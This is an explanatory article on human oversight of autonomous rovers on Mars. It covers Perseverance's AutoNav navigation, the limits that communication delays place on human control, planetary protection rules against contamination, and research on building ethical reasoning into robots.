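# Ethical oversight and human intervention for autonomous systems on Mars

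## What do machines decide on Mars, and why can people on Earth not steer them directly?

Ethical oversight of autonomous systems on Mars consists of the rules, working habits and technical limits that keep people in control of robotic spacecraft there and accountable for what the spacecraft do. Landers and rovers have worked on the Martian surface since 1976, and for most of that time engineers on Earth wrote out nearly every movement in advance. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to look for traces of ancient life and collect rock samples, instead uses software to pick most of its route between points that people have set. No space agency appears to have adopted an ethical framework specifically for such machines. Existing oversight comes from mission practice, planetary protection (the rules against carrying life between Earth and other worlds), space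 law and the agencies' general policies on artificial intelligence.

A machine on Mars counts as an autonomous system if it selects an action without a person approving that particular action. A rover that carries out the commands "drive four metres, turn left thirty degrees, take a picture" does not qualify, because people chose every step. The same rover can be autonomous on one drive and not on the next, depending on its drive mode. *Roving on the Edge*, an account by Maimone, Verma and colleagues of Perseverance's climb out of Jezero Crater, describes these modes. In UNGUARDED mode, the rover follows a path sent from Earth and ignores whatever its image processing finds. In GUARDED mode, it also follows a path from Earth but halts if its terrain map shows an obstacle ahead, so the software decides only whether to stop. In AVOID_ALL, the standard autonomous mode, the software finds a way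 round obstacles.

Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* lists three systems that make decisions aboard the rover: AutoNav, which plans its path; AEGIS, which uses wide-angle images to pick targets for one of its instruments; and the Onboard Planner, which reschedules its activities to save energy. Software also has to steer during a landing and make the first response to a fault, because neither can wait for a human decision.

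### The delay and the working day

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres a second. The distance between Earth and Mars varies from about 55 million to 400 million kilometres, so a signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes each way. This is called the light delay. Reacting to something on Mars takes twice as long, because the picture has to reach Earth before a person can send a command back.

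How far a rover gets in the meantime depends on its speed. *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*, published by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built and runs the rover, gave 120 metres an hour as a possible top speed, compared with 20 for the older Curiosity rover. In practice Perseverance has been slower, averaging 92.67 metres an hour in autonomous mode, according to Maimone and colleagues.

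| Distance to Mars | One-way delay | Round trip | Driven in that time at 120 m/h | Driven at 92.67 m/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 million km | 3.1 min | 6.1 min | 12 m | 9 m |
| 225 million km | 12.5 min | 25 min | 50 m | 39 m |
| 400 million km | 22.2 min | 44.5 min | 89 m | 69 m |

The navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). At the middle distance in the table, the rover will have driven over or well past a rock first seen at the edge of its view before any order to stop can arrive.

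On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in four hours and 24 minutes, a record for a single Martian day, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). It drove 403 of those metres in autonomous mode. If a person on Earth had to approve every metre with Mars 225 million kilometres away, the rover would wait 25 minutes for each approval and cover only about ten metres in the same time.

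That comparison understates the difficulty of human control because it assumes a continuous link with Earth. Perseverance sends most of its data through orbiters that pass overhead a few times a sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 40 minutes), for minutes at a time. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) compared the rover to a driver alone in a desert with "no more than one phone call a day".

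The mission team on Earth plans the rover's work around the sol, or Martian day. The rover finishes its activities and sends back pictures and readings. The team's engineers and scientists study them during the Martian night, write the next plan and transmit it for the Martian morning. Because a sol is about forty minutes longer than an Earth day, the Martian morning starts later each day in California and takes about five weeks to return to the same hour, so the team's working day and the rover's often don't line up.

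The Perseverance team does no new planning on weekends and holidays, so it writes longer plans to cover them. NASA described one such plan, for sols 350 to 352, in which the rover drove 509.75 metres without intervention from the ground. At the time, this was the longest distance any Mars rover had covered on a single plan.

Some interruptions to contact last for days or weeks. Roughly every two years, the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts the radio link, and a garbled command could be worse than none. IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* reported that the rover stood still for a month around the turn of 2026 for this reason. Maimone and colleagues report that a year earlier, the Eaton fire in California closed the laboratory to all but emergency staff and stopped the rover's operations for twelve days.

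### How AutoNav picks a path

People choose Perseverance's destination, and AutoNav works out how to get there. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes the version of AutoNav that was ready shortly before the landing.

The rover's cameras take pictures in pairs, like two eyes. Software matches the two images, computes how far away each point lies, and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. It then converts the cloud into a height map, a grid centred on the rover in which each square holds the average height of the points inside it.

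A second, coarser grid records a penalty for each square, which rises with the ground's tilt, its roughness and the time needed to cross it. A square gets an infinite penalty, which rules it out, if its tilt is extreme or if it breaches a "keep-in" or "keep-out" zone that people have drawn. Ground the cameras have not yet seen gets a higher penalty than flat ground they have seen.

Next the software lays out the possible moves. The rover cannot steer while driving, so every path consists of turns on the spot and arcs of constant curvature. In the set-up that Abcouwer and colleagues tested, the software considered 14 options for the initial turn (including no turn), 11 for a first three-metre arc and 11 for a second, which gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 candidate paths reaching about six metres ahead. It sorts the paths by a score that combines the time needed to steer, a penalty for the ground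 along the way and an estimate of the lowest-penalty route from the end of the path to the goal.

The software runs its safety check, an algorithm called ACE (Approximate Clearance Evaluation), only at this point. Starting with the best-scoring path, ACE takes the highest and lowest ground that each wheel could touch at regular points along it and uses these heights to compute how far the rover could tip, how far its suspension could bend and how close its underside could come to the ground. If any of these worst cases breaks a limit, the software rejects the path. It continues down the list until it has examined enough candidates, then chooses the best-scoring one that passed. The rover drives only the first metre of that path, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, before it takes new pictures and starts again.

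The steps follow this order because the rover's computing power is limited. Each ACE calculation takes an estimated 10 to 20 milliseconds on its slow, radiation-proof processor. Checking all 1,694 paths would require more than 22,000 calculations and take over three minutes for each metre of progress. If the software has no answer by the time the current move ends, the rover must stop and wait. Abcouwer and colleagues' simulations predicted that in difficult terrain the check would exceed its time limit in 20 per cent of planning cycles.

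ACE is cautious by design, but it depends on camera data. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) reports tests in which errors in that data sometimes led a test rover to exceed ACE's computed bounds. The bounds held 98.74 per cent of the time, and every time once a 15 millimetre margin was added for camera error. Such a margin doesn't help with sand, because AutoNav looks for shapes such as boulders and steep slopes, and a sand trap can be smooth. The engineers who plan the drives have to spot sand in images and draw keep-out zones around it.

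### Global Localization

A keep-out zone is only as reliable as the rover's estimate of its own position. Perseverance estimates its movement by comparing successive camera images (visual odometry). Small errors add up, and on a long drive the estimate can be off by as much as 35 metres. As the uncertainty grows, the rover could be closer to a hazard than its estimate shows, so the software may end the drive early. Until 2026, specialists on Earth had to correct the position by matching a panorama from the rover against pictures from orbit. The team sent the correction back with the instructions for the next drive, and the process could take a day or more.

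Global Localization does this matching on Mars. The rover takes five pairs of images covering all directions, software converts them into an overhead view, and an algorithm compares that view with an orbital map stored on board. This locates the rover to within about 25 centimetres in about two minutes. The team tested the algorithm on data from 264 earlier stops, and NASA JPL reports that it found the right location every time.

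The rover's positioning program runs on a smartphone-class processor that originally served the radio link with the Ingenuity helicopter. The chip is fast but has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 memory cells that could not reliably hold their contents. They stopped the program from using those cells and set it to run more than once, accepting an answer only if two runs agree, nominally to within ten centimetres. On 2 February 2026, at the end of a 159-metre autonomous drive, the first run failed on a memory error and the next two gave identical results. The rover's main computer then used that answer to update its own position estimate.

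NASA JPL says the rover can now receive commands to drive "potentially unlimited distances without calling home". This is slightly overstated, since the February drive relied on a map of about one square kilometre that people had prepared and uploaded, and people still set the destination. But the change matters for oversight because the old position check, though slow, meant that someone on Earth looked at where the rover was before it went on.

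### The record, and what it counts

Verma (2026), the chief engineer for Perseverance's robotic operations, announced that the rover's odometer reached 45.22 kilometres on 11 October 2026. Perseverance thus passed the Opportunity rover's 45.16 kilometres and became the most travelled vehicle on any world other than Earth. Leong (2026) reports in *NASA Mars Rover Sets Record That Was 15 Years In The Making* that Perseverance drove over 90 per cent of its distance autonomously, compared with roughly 5 per cent for Opportunity and its twin Spirit. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives a figure of 6.2 per cent for Curiosity.

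Maimone and colleagues also use the 90 per cent figure, but in their breakdown of the 42.3 kilometres commanded up to December 2025, the AVOID_ALL drive mode accounts for 75.28 per cent. Another 23.42 per cent was UNGUARDED, on paths from Earth. The likeliest explanation is that the 90 per cent figure counts all the distance over which AutoNav evaluated the terrain, since the rover can do this while keeping to a path that people chose. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that AutoNav was used to "evaluate" 88 per cent of the first 17.7 kilometres. It gives Opportunity's total on the same basis as 2.4 kilometres, about 5 per cent of its journey, which fits the usual comparison.

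If that reading is right, both numbers are correct but measure different things. The lower one is more useful for oversight because it measures how far the wheels followed a path that no person had chosen, about 32 of 42 kilometres.

### Levels of autonomy

Europe's space agencies and industry write common engineering standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). The October 2025 revision of its standard ECSS-E-ST-70-11C sorts mission execution into four levels (ECSS, 2025).

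| Level | What the spacecraft does |
|---|---|
| E1 | Works under real-time control from the ground, with limited onboard capability for safety |
| E2 | Carries out operations that people planned in advance and stored on board |
| E3 | Adapts, by responding to events with procedures held on board |
| E4 | Pursues goals, and replans the mission on board to reach them |

The light delay rules out E1 for ordinary work on Mars. The other three levels describe whole missions rather than single functions, but Perseverance's drive modes fit them fairly well. An UNGUARDED drive looks like E2, a GUARDED drive that halts at a rock looks like E3, and AutoNav driving to a distant point resembles E4, at least in character. A rover can move up and down the scale within a week, so a single label such as "highly autonomous" gives little information about who chose any given action.

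At every level, ECSS requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on and off. A function that people have switched off in normal operation must stay off until they switch it on again. The spacecraft must report every onboard action of operational significance. It must also be able to operate without contact for a set period, which for deep-space missions is typically ten days plus the longest interruption caused by the Sun. The standard does not govern NASA's rovers, but the fire closure of 2025 lasted twelve days, which suggests that ten days is not a generous allowance.

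### Three forms of human oversight

A person can control an autonomous system before, during or after it acts. In prior approval, someone authorises an action, or the limits on it, before the command goes out. In live supervision, someone watches the action as it happens and can stop it. In later review, someone examines the action afterwards and changes what the machine may do next.

The communication delay between Earth and Mars rules out live supervision, which is what most people picture when they hear that a human is "in control". This is true of driving and even more clearly of landing. A drive spread over three sols lasts long enough for a person to call it off after the first, but the mission team typically writes such plans for days when no one will be planning, so the chance to intervene is mostly theoretical.

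People still approve the rover's destination, the zones it must keep out of and the numbers that define an acceptable risk, but they don't approve each turn AutoNav makes at a boulder. Perseverance landed with a limit of 16 degrees on the tilt that AutoNav could accept, which engineers had derived from the worst results of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand. For two months in the spring of 2024, the ground was too steep or too rocky for the rover's settings, and AutoNav could not drive at all. Verma reports that the team has since raised the limit to 24 degrees, after thousands of simulations, and cut the clearance required under the rover's belly to 20 centimetres. With each such change, people authorise many future actions that none of them will see beforehand.

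People on Earth also decide what a rover's autonomy is used for. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) reports that in March 2022 the scientists wanted to reach an ancient river delta more than five kilometres away, so the team chose to prioritise autonomous driving and keep science stops to a minimum.

People on Earth can still review a rover's drives afterwards despite the signal delay, because review doesn't need to be fast. In late November 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, and two drives ended in faults. According to Maimone and colleagues, the engineers knew from the mechanical design that the rover could still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and the ground there was firm. So for the drive of 3 December they switched off the standard response to such failures and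 instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. The failures continued for the first 26 metres, after which the ground had more visible features and the system recovered. The team could learn from the two earlier drives because both had ended with the rover halted and in working order.

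## What can an autonomous decision on Mars harm?

When two of Perseverance's drives failed in late November 2024, its team lost little more than some time, and the engineers could change a setting and try again. Other mistakes on Mars cannot be undone. A machine's bad decision there can destroy scientific evidence, wreck a spacecraft, damage a historic site or carry Earth's microbes to a place where they could grow. It cannot hurt anyone nearby until crews arrive.

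Of the things an autonomous decision can harm, scientific evidence is the easiest to lose without noticing. A drill destroys the piece of rock it samples, and a wheel can crush a layer that scientists would have wanted to see intact. AutoNav's terrain penalties don't account for scientific interest, so the software treats a rare, flat outcrop as good terrain for driving unless someone has drawn a keep-out zone around it.

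A rover like Perseverance costs the public billions of dollars, and nobody can pull it out of a sand trap. When it stops for good, scientists also lose whatever else it would have found.

An autonomous decision on Mars can harm the interests of people outside the mission, including people not yet born. *The Future of Space Activities and Preservation on Mars* (Profitiliotis and Haqq-Misra, 2023) describes a 2004 proposal by Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck for "planetary parks", areas of Mars that people would leave unaltered. The parks were meant to protect the geology's intrinsic value, the beauty of certain landscapes, places for future generations to enjoy, typical terrain for later study, and the sites of past missions. A panel of experts on preserving Mars, surveyed for the 2023 paper, also favoured protecting a range of values. The panel was small, with a target of 20 members, and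 the candidates came from Western organisations, so its agreement is weak evidence of what the rest of the world would want.

Biological contamination has by far the most detailed rules of these harms, because it could spread beyond where it started and outlast the mission that caused it.

### How microbes get to Mars

The people who build spacecraft shed microbes onto them. Some microbes settle on exposed surfaces, and others end up between bolted parts or inside paints, glues and foams. The hardiest are spores, a dormant form that certain bacteria take on when conditions turn bad. The strong ultraviolet light in Martian sunlight kills many exposed cells, but a spore inside a joint or under paint has some shelter. Even if a rover drops a spore where it can't grow, the spore could travel to a more habitable place and revive there.

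Engineers limit the number of microbes on a spacecraft by assembling it in cleanrooms and treating some parts with heat or other methods. To check the result, they take samples, heat them to 80°C for 15 minutes, and count the colonies that grow on a nutrient jelly at 32°C over 72 hours. All the Mars limits are based on this spore count. It indicates how clean the spacecraft is but leaves out many microbes, which die in the heating or won't grow on that jelly.

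### The treaty and the COSPAR policy

The legal basis for these limits is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It requires states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", to avoid adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. The article doesn't define harmful contamination or specify which measures are appropriate.

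The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, fills that gap with a voluntary policy for states. The current version is COSPAR (2026), which COSPAR's governing bureau approved in November 2025. NASA turns the policy into requirements for its own projects, chiefly through *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), which assigns duties to officials, and *Implementing Planetary Protection Requirements for Space Flight* (2022), which sets the technical limits. The first has a printed expiry date of 24 September 2026, and it is unclear whether NASA has extended or replaced it. There are even fewer rules for crewed missions. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) marks the agency's interim directive on human missions to Mars as cancelled.

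The policy sorts missions into five categories according to their destination and what they do there. Category I covers missions to places of no direct interest for studying the origin of life, and Category V covers any mission that brings samples back. Mars orbiters fall into Category III and Mars landers into Category IV, which has three subdivisions.

| Category | Type of Mars lander | Limit on spores |
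|---|---|---|
| IVa | Carries no instruments to look for living organisms | 300,000 on surfaces, averaging no more than 300 per square metre; 500,000 in total, including those inside joints and materials |
| IVb | Looks for living organisms, or collects samples for return | As IVa, and no more than 30 on the surfaces of the whole lander or of the parts that handle samples |
| IVc | Enters a special region, where Earth organisms could multiply | As IVa, and no more than 30 on the surfaces of the whole lander; if it drives or drills its way in, cleaning the parts that touch the region is enough |

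The limit of 30 spores is the IVa surface limit divided by ten thousand. Engineers calculate the final number of spores by measuring how many are present before a sterilising treatment and applying the treatment's known kill rate. They must also have a way to stop dirtier hardware from recontaminating parts cleaned to this level.

Instead of meeting the spore limits, a NASA mission may show by rigorous analysis that it has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a live organism into an environment where it could multiply. Under NASA's standard, if a plausible landing failure could cause contamination, the 30-spore limit applies to the whole lander, even if the mission plan avoids special regions.

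Cleaning a spacecraft before launch still protects Mars after people lose control of it. An orbiter can comply either by showing that it is unlikely to hit Mars for 50 years or by meeting the IVa spore limits. NASA's MAVEN orbiter complied by meeting the spore limits. NASA lost contact with it on 6 December 2025, and Benardini and colleagues reported the following month that teams were still trying to regain contact. If MAVEN eventually falls to the surface, its cleanliness will protect Mars even if no one can command it.

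Protecting Mars from a rover's spores depends on where the rover goes as well as how clean it is, because the permitted spore count varies by destination. A rover that meets only the IVa limit can carry ten thousand times as many spores on its surfaces as the IVc limit allows. If its software drives it into a special region, nobody can clean it further before it enters. NASA's rules require the project manager to tell the agency's planetary protection officer about relevant discoveries and anomalies during the mission, and the officer helps decide whether operations should change. By the time of this review, the rover may already have driven through the region.

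### Special regions

A special region is a place where organisms from Earth are likely to replicate, or where people have good reason to think that living Martian organisms could exist. COSPAR treats Earth organisms as likely to replicate where the temperature is above -28°C and the water activity is above 0.5 at the same time. Water activity measures how much of a material's water is available to living things, on a scale where pure water has a value of 1. Both thresholds include a safety margin, since they are somewhat below the lowest values at which scientists have reported Earth organisms reproducing.

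Most of the Martian surface seems to fail this test, though some pockets may pass it. COSPAR currently designates no place as a special region on the grounds of possible Martian life. A spacecraft can also create a special region by accident, for example if a warm power source comes to rest on buried ice and melts it. The policy calls for such situations to be evaluated case by case.

AutoNav detects hazards such as slopes and boulders, so it cannot recognise a special region, which is defined by temperature and water activity. As with sand, protection has to come from keep-out zones, which people would draw here from orbital data and earlier observations. Global Localization helps the rover stay outside these zones, but even a perfectly located rover can enter a special region if its map is out of date. Under NASA's rules, new discoveries can change the constraints on a mission while it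 is under way.

### Can contamination be undone?

People could in principle retrieve a dropped tool, but not an organism that has begun to multiply underground. The organism could spread through connected water or ice, use up nutrients that any native organisms need, and leave chemical traces that look like signs of life.

That last effect would harm science even if Mars turned out to be lifeless. COSPAR warns that a false positive, mistaking contamination from Earth for Martian life, could keep a returned sample in containment and lead to needlessly strict rules for every later mission. Scientists could often identify an ordinary Earth bacterium by its DNA, but contamination would be harder to recognize if Martian life were related to ours, which is possible because meteorites have carried rock between the planets.

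Microbes that reach Mars don't always do lasting damage. Christopher McKay, a planetary scientist at NASA, has argued that explorers should keep their work "biologically reversible", so that people could still remove Earth's microbes if they found Martian life. A dormant spore on a parked rover arguably meets that condition, but a colony growing in an aquifer does not. The serious loss comes when microbes replicate, which is why the rules focus so heavily on the few places where they might.

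The policy also limits how far ahead planners must consider contamination. COSPAR sets the "period of biological exploration" for Mars at 50 years from launch, so for Perseverance, launched in 2020, it ends in 2070. For the icy moons of the outer planets, the period is 1,000 years. COSPAR attributes the difference to how often it expects missions to visit, so the 50 years reflect a guess about the pace of human exploration rather than how long spores survive. The calculation doesn't cover later harm, which would matter if exploration goes more slowly than planned or if people in 2100 still care about an untouched Mars.

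### Would Martian microbes matter in themselves?

The current rules protect Mars mainly as a place to study. NASA defines harmful contamination as material that damages the study of chemical evolution and the origin of life, or that has bad consequences for people and Earth's biosphere. COSPAR states that its policy does not protect celestial bodies "for their own sake". It also states that the policy doesn't cover planetary environments or cultural heritage sites, so a rover could drive over the remains of an old lander without breaking any planetary protection rule.

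Several writers think this leaves out something important. McKay holds that life with a separate origin from ours would deserve respect even if it consisted only of microbes, and that people might have a duty to help it flourish. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston goes further and finds value in whatever nature has shaped into something distinctive, living or not. Cockell argues that because a microbe maintains itself and can fare well or badly, it has interests, in a minimal sense, that others can damage.

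The strongest argument for protecting Martian microbes for their own sake uses a hypothetical case in which researchers have recorded everything about them and nobody has any further use for them. If it would still be wrong to wipe them out for convenience, their value can't consist only in what people learn from them.

Kelly Smith, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of astrobiology, rejects this conclusion. He thinks moral standing depends on capacities such as reasoning and living in a society. Microbes have neither, so they matter only through their importance to beings that do. That importance could still be enormous, since a second example of life would transform biology. The main argument for his view is consistency. People kill bacteria every time they boil water or wash their hands, and hardly anyone considers this even slightly wrong. Those who place the value in the species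 or the biosphere instead of the individual cell have to explain how a species can have interests.

Cockell's side can reply that even weak interests count. Health and food easily outweigh the interests of bacteria on Earth, but saving a rover a few days of driving is a much weaker reason to harm microbes. Smith's side can answer the imagined case by suggesting that we may hesitate because we doubt that scientists could ever finish learning from the only other life we know. They might add that this explanation is simpler than one that relies on a kind of value nobody can observe.

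For a robotic mission today, the two sides recommend almost the same thing, because a lander that contaminates Martian life also ruins the study of it. They disagree about what to do once the 50 years have run out, once scientists have the samples they want, or once people want the same ground for something else. A rover that complies fully with current policy satisfies Smith's side but meets the other side's requirements only where they match his.

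### A short cut across doubtful ground

An invented case shows how the choice of principle affects a route. A rover can reach an outcrop by crossing a hollow or by going round it. None of these numbers comes from a real mission:

- Going round takes 3 sols longer and carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of trapping the rover for good. The rover has 2,000 sols of work left.
- There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hollow contains a special region.
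- If it does, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the wheels leave behind an organism that multiplies.

The chance of contamination from one crossing is therefore 1 in 50,000.

An expected-value calculation multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. The expected loss from going round is 3 sols plus 2,000 ÷ 5,000, or 3.4 sols. To compare this with crossing, someone has to express the harm of contamination in sols. If contaminating Mars is as bad as losing 100,000 sols of rover work, the expected loss from crossing is 100,000 ÷ 50,000, or 2 sols, but it rises to 10 sols if contamination is as bad as losing 500,000.

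A third option is to stop for one sol and examine the hollow. If we generously assume that the rover's instruments could settle the question, the rover would lose that sol and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of also needing the detour.

| Choice | Expected loss if contamination equals 100,000 sols | Expected loss if it equals 500,000 sols |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the hollow | 2.0 sols | 10.0 sols |
| Go round | 3.4 sols | 3.4 sols |
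| Examine it first | 1.0 sol | 1.0 sol |

Without the third option, the answer changes if the harm exceeds 170,000 sols, and the team cannot determine by measurement whether it does. People who think Martian microbes matter in themselves will choose a higher figure than people who don't, and some will refuse to give one. The probabilities are no more certain. If the chance of a special region were 1 in 100, the expected harm from crossing would be 20 sols even at the lower valuation.

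Small risks also add up. One crossing with a risk of 1 in 50,000 is well below NASA's limit of 1 in 10,000, but that limit covers the whole mission. Software that assessed each drive separately could approve five such crossings, which together would use up the limit.

Under a strict prohibition, "never enter ground that might be a special region", the rover goes round the hollow. This rule is practical because nobody has to weigh harm to Mars against other losses, and an engineer can check before the drive that the route obeys it. But "might be" needs a cut-off, since the chance is never exactly zero and a rover that avoided every conceivable risk could not move. The rule also ignores the downsides of the detour. The rover would have to go round even if doing so carried a 1 in 5 chance of losing it.

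The precautionary principle, as governments adopted it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Contamination fits that description, so the team should take precautions without waiting for proof that the hollow is special. This favours the detour or, better, the extra sol of study. But the principle doesn't define how much precaution is enough. A stronger version, which forbids an action until someone has shown it to be safe, can forbid every option at once. The detour might also cross doubtful ground, and could leave the rover stuck there permanently.

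Examining the hollow first does well under all three approaches, mainly because a one-sol delay matters far less than an irreversible mistake. This conclusion depends on the generous assumption about the instruments. If they could only make such a mistake somewhat less likely, the team would still face the original choice.

AutoNav's cost map could already express two of these rules. The prohibition would be a keep-out zone over the hollow, and the expected-value trade would be a large but finite penalty for entering it. A person would have to mark the hollow before the rover sets off and, for the trade, also choose the penalty.

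## Can moral judgement be built into the machine, or must people supply it?

In the route example, AutoNav could avoid the hollow only if a person had marked it beforehand. Some researchers want machines to take on more of this judgement by reasoning about ethics themselves. So far, rover engineers have turned values into limits, which the software applies without processing the reasons for them. The sociologist Janet Vertesi, who studies NASA's spacecraft teams, would keep judgement within a team in which robots extend what people can do.

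In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor provides terms for comparing these views. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to different situations and can find a reasonable answer when the principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as adult humans do. Moor doubts that full agents will exist in the foreseeable future, but thinks anyone who aims only for implicit ones is "content with too little".

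### Machines that reason about ethics

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues want an autonomous aircraft to be able to break the Rules of the Air to save a life, as a human pilot would. They argue that engineers can inspect a program's ethical rules and prove that it follows them, whereas nobody can determine in advance how a person will behave. This argument is stronger on Mars, where a machine in trouble cannot get instructions from anyone.

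According to Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at Georgia Tech developed the earliest system of this kind. The group's ethical governor sits between an autonomous weapon and the software that controls it. When the software proposes a lethal action, the governor turns the available information into logical statements, such as that the target is near a hospital. It checks these against prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and vetoes the action if it would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet. If the action passes, the governor looks for the weapon, aim and firing position that would stop the target with the least harm to bystanders.

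Arkin, who set out the governor's design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, told the New York Times in 2008 that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than humans currently do. The governor depends on the robot correctly telling legitimate targets from everyone else. Dennis and Fisher note that the case studies assumed this ability and supplied the information in advance, so they tested the governor's reasoning but not the robot's perception.

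Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory has the robot simulate its options before it acts. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an experiment in which a small wheeled robot heads for a target while avoiding a hole, and other robots play humans moving towards the hole. A "consequence engine" predicts the outcome of each action for everyone involved. In the basic design, an outcome scores 0 if the human stays safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If all actions leave the human equally safe, the robot carries on with its ordinary safe behaviour. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the human, so it may collide with the human to prevent a fall.

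With one "human" in danger, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs, including both in 9 per cent, and neither in roughly 42 per cent. The results depended on noise, on which "human" moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach them. The robot's rule for choosing whom to rescue was sound enough, but such a rule does not ensure that a robot arrives in time.

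### How one of these programs chooses

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a prototype called Ethan for unmanned aircraft. In one of their scenarios, an aircraft is lining up on a runway when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, there are lights on both sides of the runway, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. Ethan works through the problem as follows:

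1. Before the flight, the designers list the ethical concerns for each phase of it and rank them, with higher numbers for worse violations. Here, damaging the aircraft itself ranks 1, hitting airport equipment 2, hitting a person 3 and hitting a manned aircraft 4.
2. The program uses its ordinary plans, which the designers assume to be ethical, as long as one of them works. After the brake failure none applies, so it asks a separate route planner for alternatives.
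3. The planner returns three routes and lists the concerns that each one puts at risk.
4. The program compares the routes at the gravest rank that any of them violates, and prefers those with fewer violations at that rank. If routes tie, it compares them at the next rank down.
5. It carries out the best route. If that fails, the program excludes it and tries the best of the rest.

| Route | What it puts at risk | Ranks |
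|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, person | 1, 3 |
| Straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 |

Ethan turns left, because the worst thing it might do there is break some lights. In another scenario, an aircraft low on fuel has to choose between a field with power lines (ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1), a field with people in it (ranks 5 and 2) and an empty road (ranks 4 and 2). The field with people is ruled out first because it is the only option with a rank 5. The other two both have a rank 4, but only the field with power lines has a rank 3, so the aircraft chooses the road.

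This method does not account for how likely or how severe a violation is. It also never lets several lesser harms outweigh a greater one, so it would select a route that risked ten violations of rank 3 over a route that risked one of rank 4.

The designers then checked Ethan in a scenario involving an aircraft on a collision course, using a model checker, a program that works through every possible run of another program. They proved that whenever Ethan's chosen plan violated a concern, every untried alternative violated one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer. The designers leave open whether the method would scale to larger systems, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes fully formal verification of complete, complex systems as unrealistic.

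Such a proof is relative to the ranking and to the information the program receives. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, says that in an unpredictable world we can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

### Values written in as limits

Designers can also put values into a machine without giving it any ethical concepts. They express the values as constraints, priorities and safety margins, and the software finds the best action within them. In AutoNav, a keep-out zone is a constraint, the terrain penalties set priorities, and the 15 millimetres that made the ACE safety check reliable in testing is a margin. Raising the tilt limit from 16 to 24 degrees reflected a judgement about how much risk to the rover was worth taking to keep it moving, but the software receives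 only the number.

The best argument for designed limits is that people make the moral decision in advance and can see what they have decided. Limits also suit the rover's slow processor, which already has difficulty checking its paths in time. Dennis and colleagues also cite Matteo Turilli, who writes on the ethics of computing. He argues that a person may choose to ignore a rule and accept the punishment, but punishment means nothing to a machine, so ethical rules for machines have to block an action before it happens. Even Ethan relies on designed limits most of the time, since it uses its ethical ranking only when it has no ordinary plans left.

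AutoNav is an implicit ethical agent by Moor's definitions. The philosopher Stevens Wandmacher argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (2016) that only full ethical agents are agents at all, so he would object to calling AutoNav an agent. In his view, any ethics AutoNav has belongs to its designers. This dispute doesn't change the software, but it discourages people from talking as if the rover had decided what matters.

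No Mars mission appears to have carried software that reasons explicitly about ethics, though the evidence is indirect. AutoNav's published design includes no ethical principles. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey of the main systems with explicit ethical reasoning covers autonomous weapons, health care, laboratory robots and unmanned aircraft, but no spacecraft. Bremner and colleagues mention work on verified decision-making for spacecraft, but a program can make verified decisions without containing any ethical principles. An older lander or orbiter could still be an exception.

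### Judgement kept with the team

Vertesi (2019), in *Seeing Like a Rover*, instead attributes decisions about what a rover does and where it goes to interactions within a large group. This view is supported by her fieldwork, in which she spent more than two years immersed in the mission of the Spirit and Opportunity rovers, according to Robohub's interview with her, *Seeing Like a Rover* (2020). Her book of the same title follows team members as they negotiate over what to photograph, process the pictures, and use them to reach a consensus.

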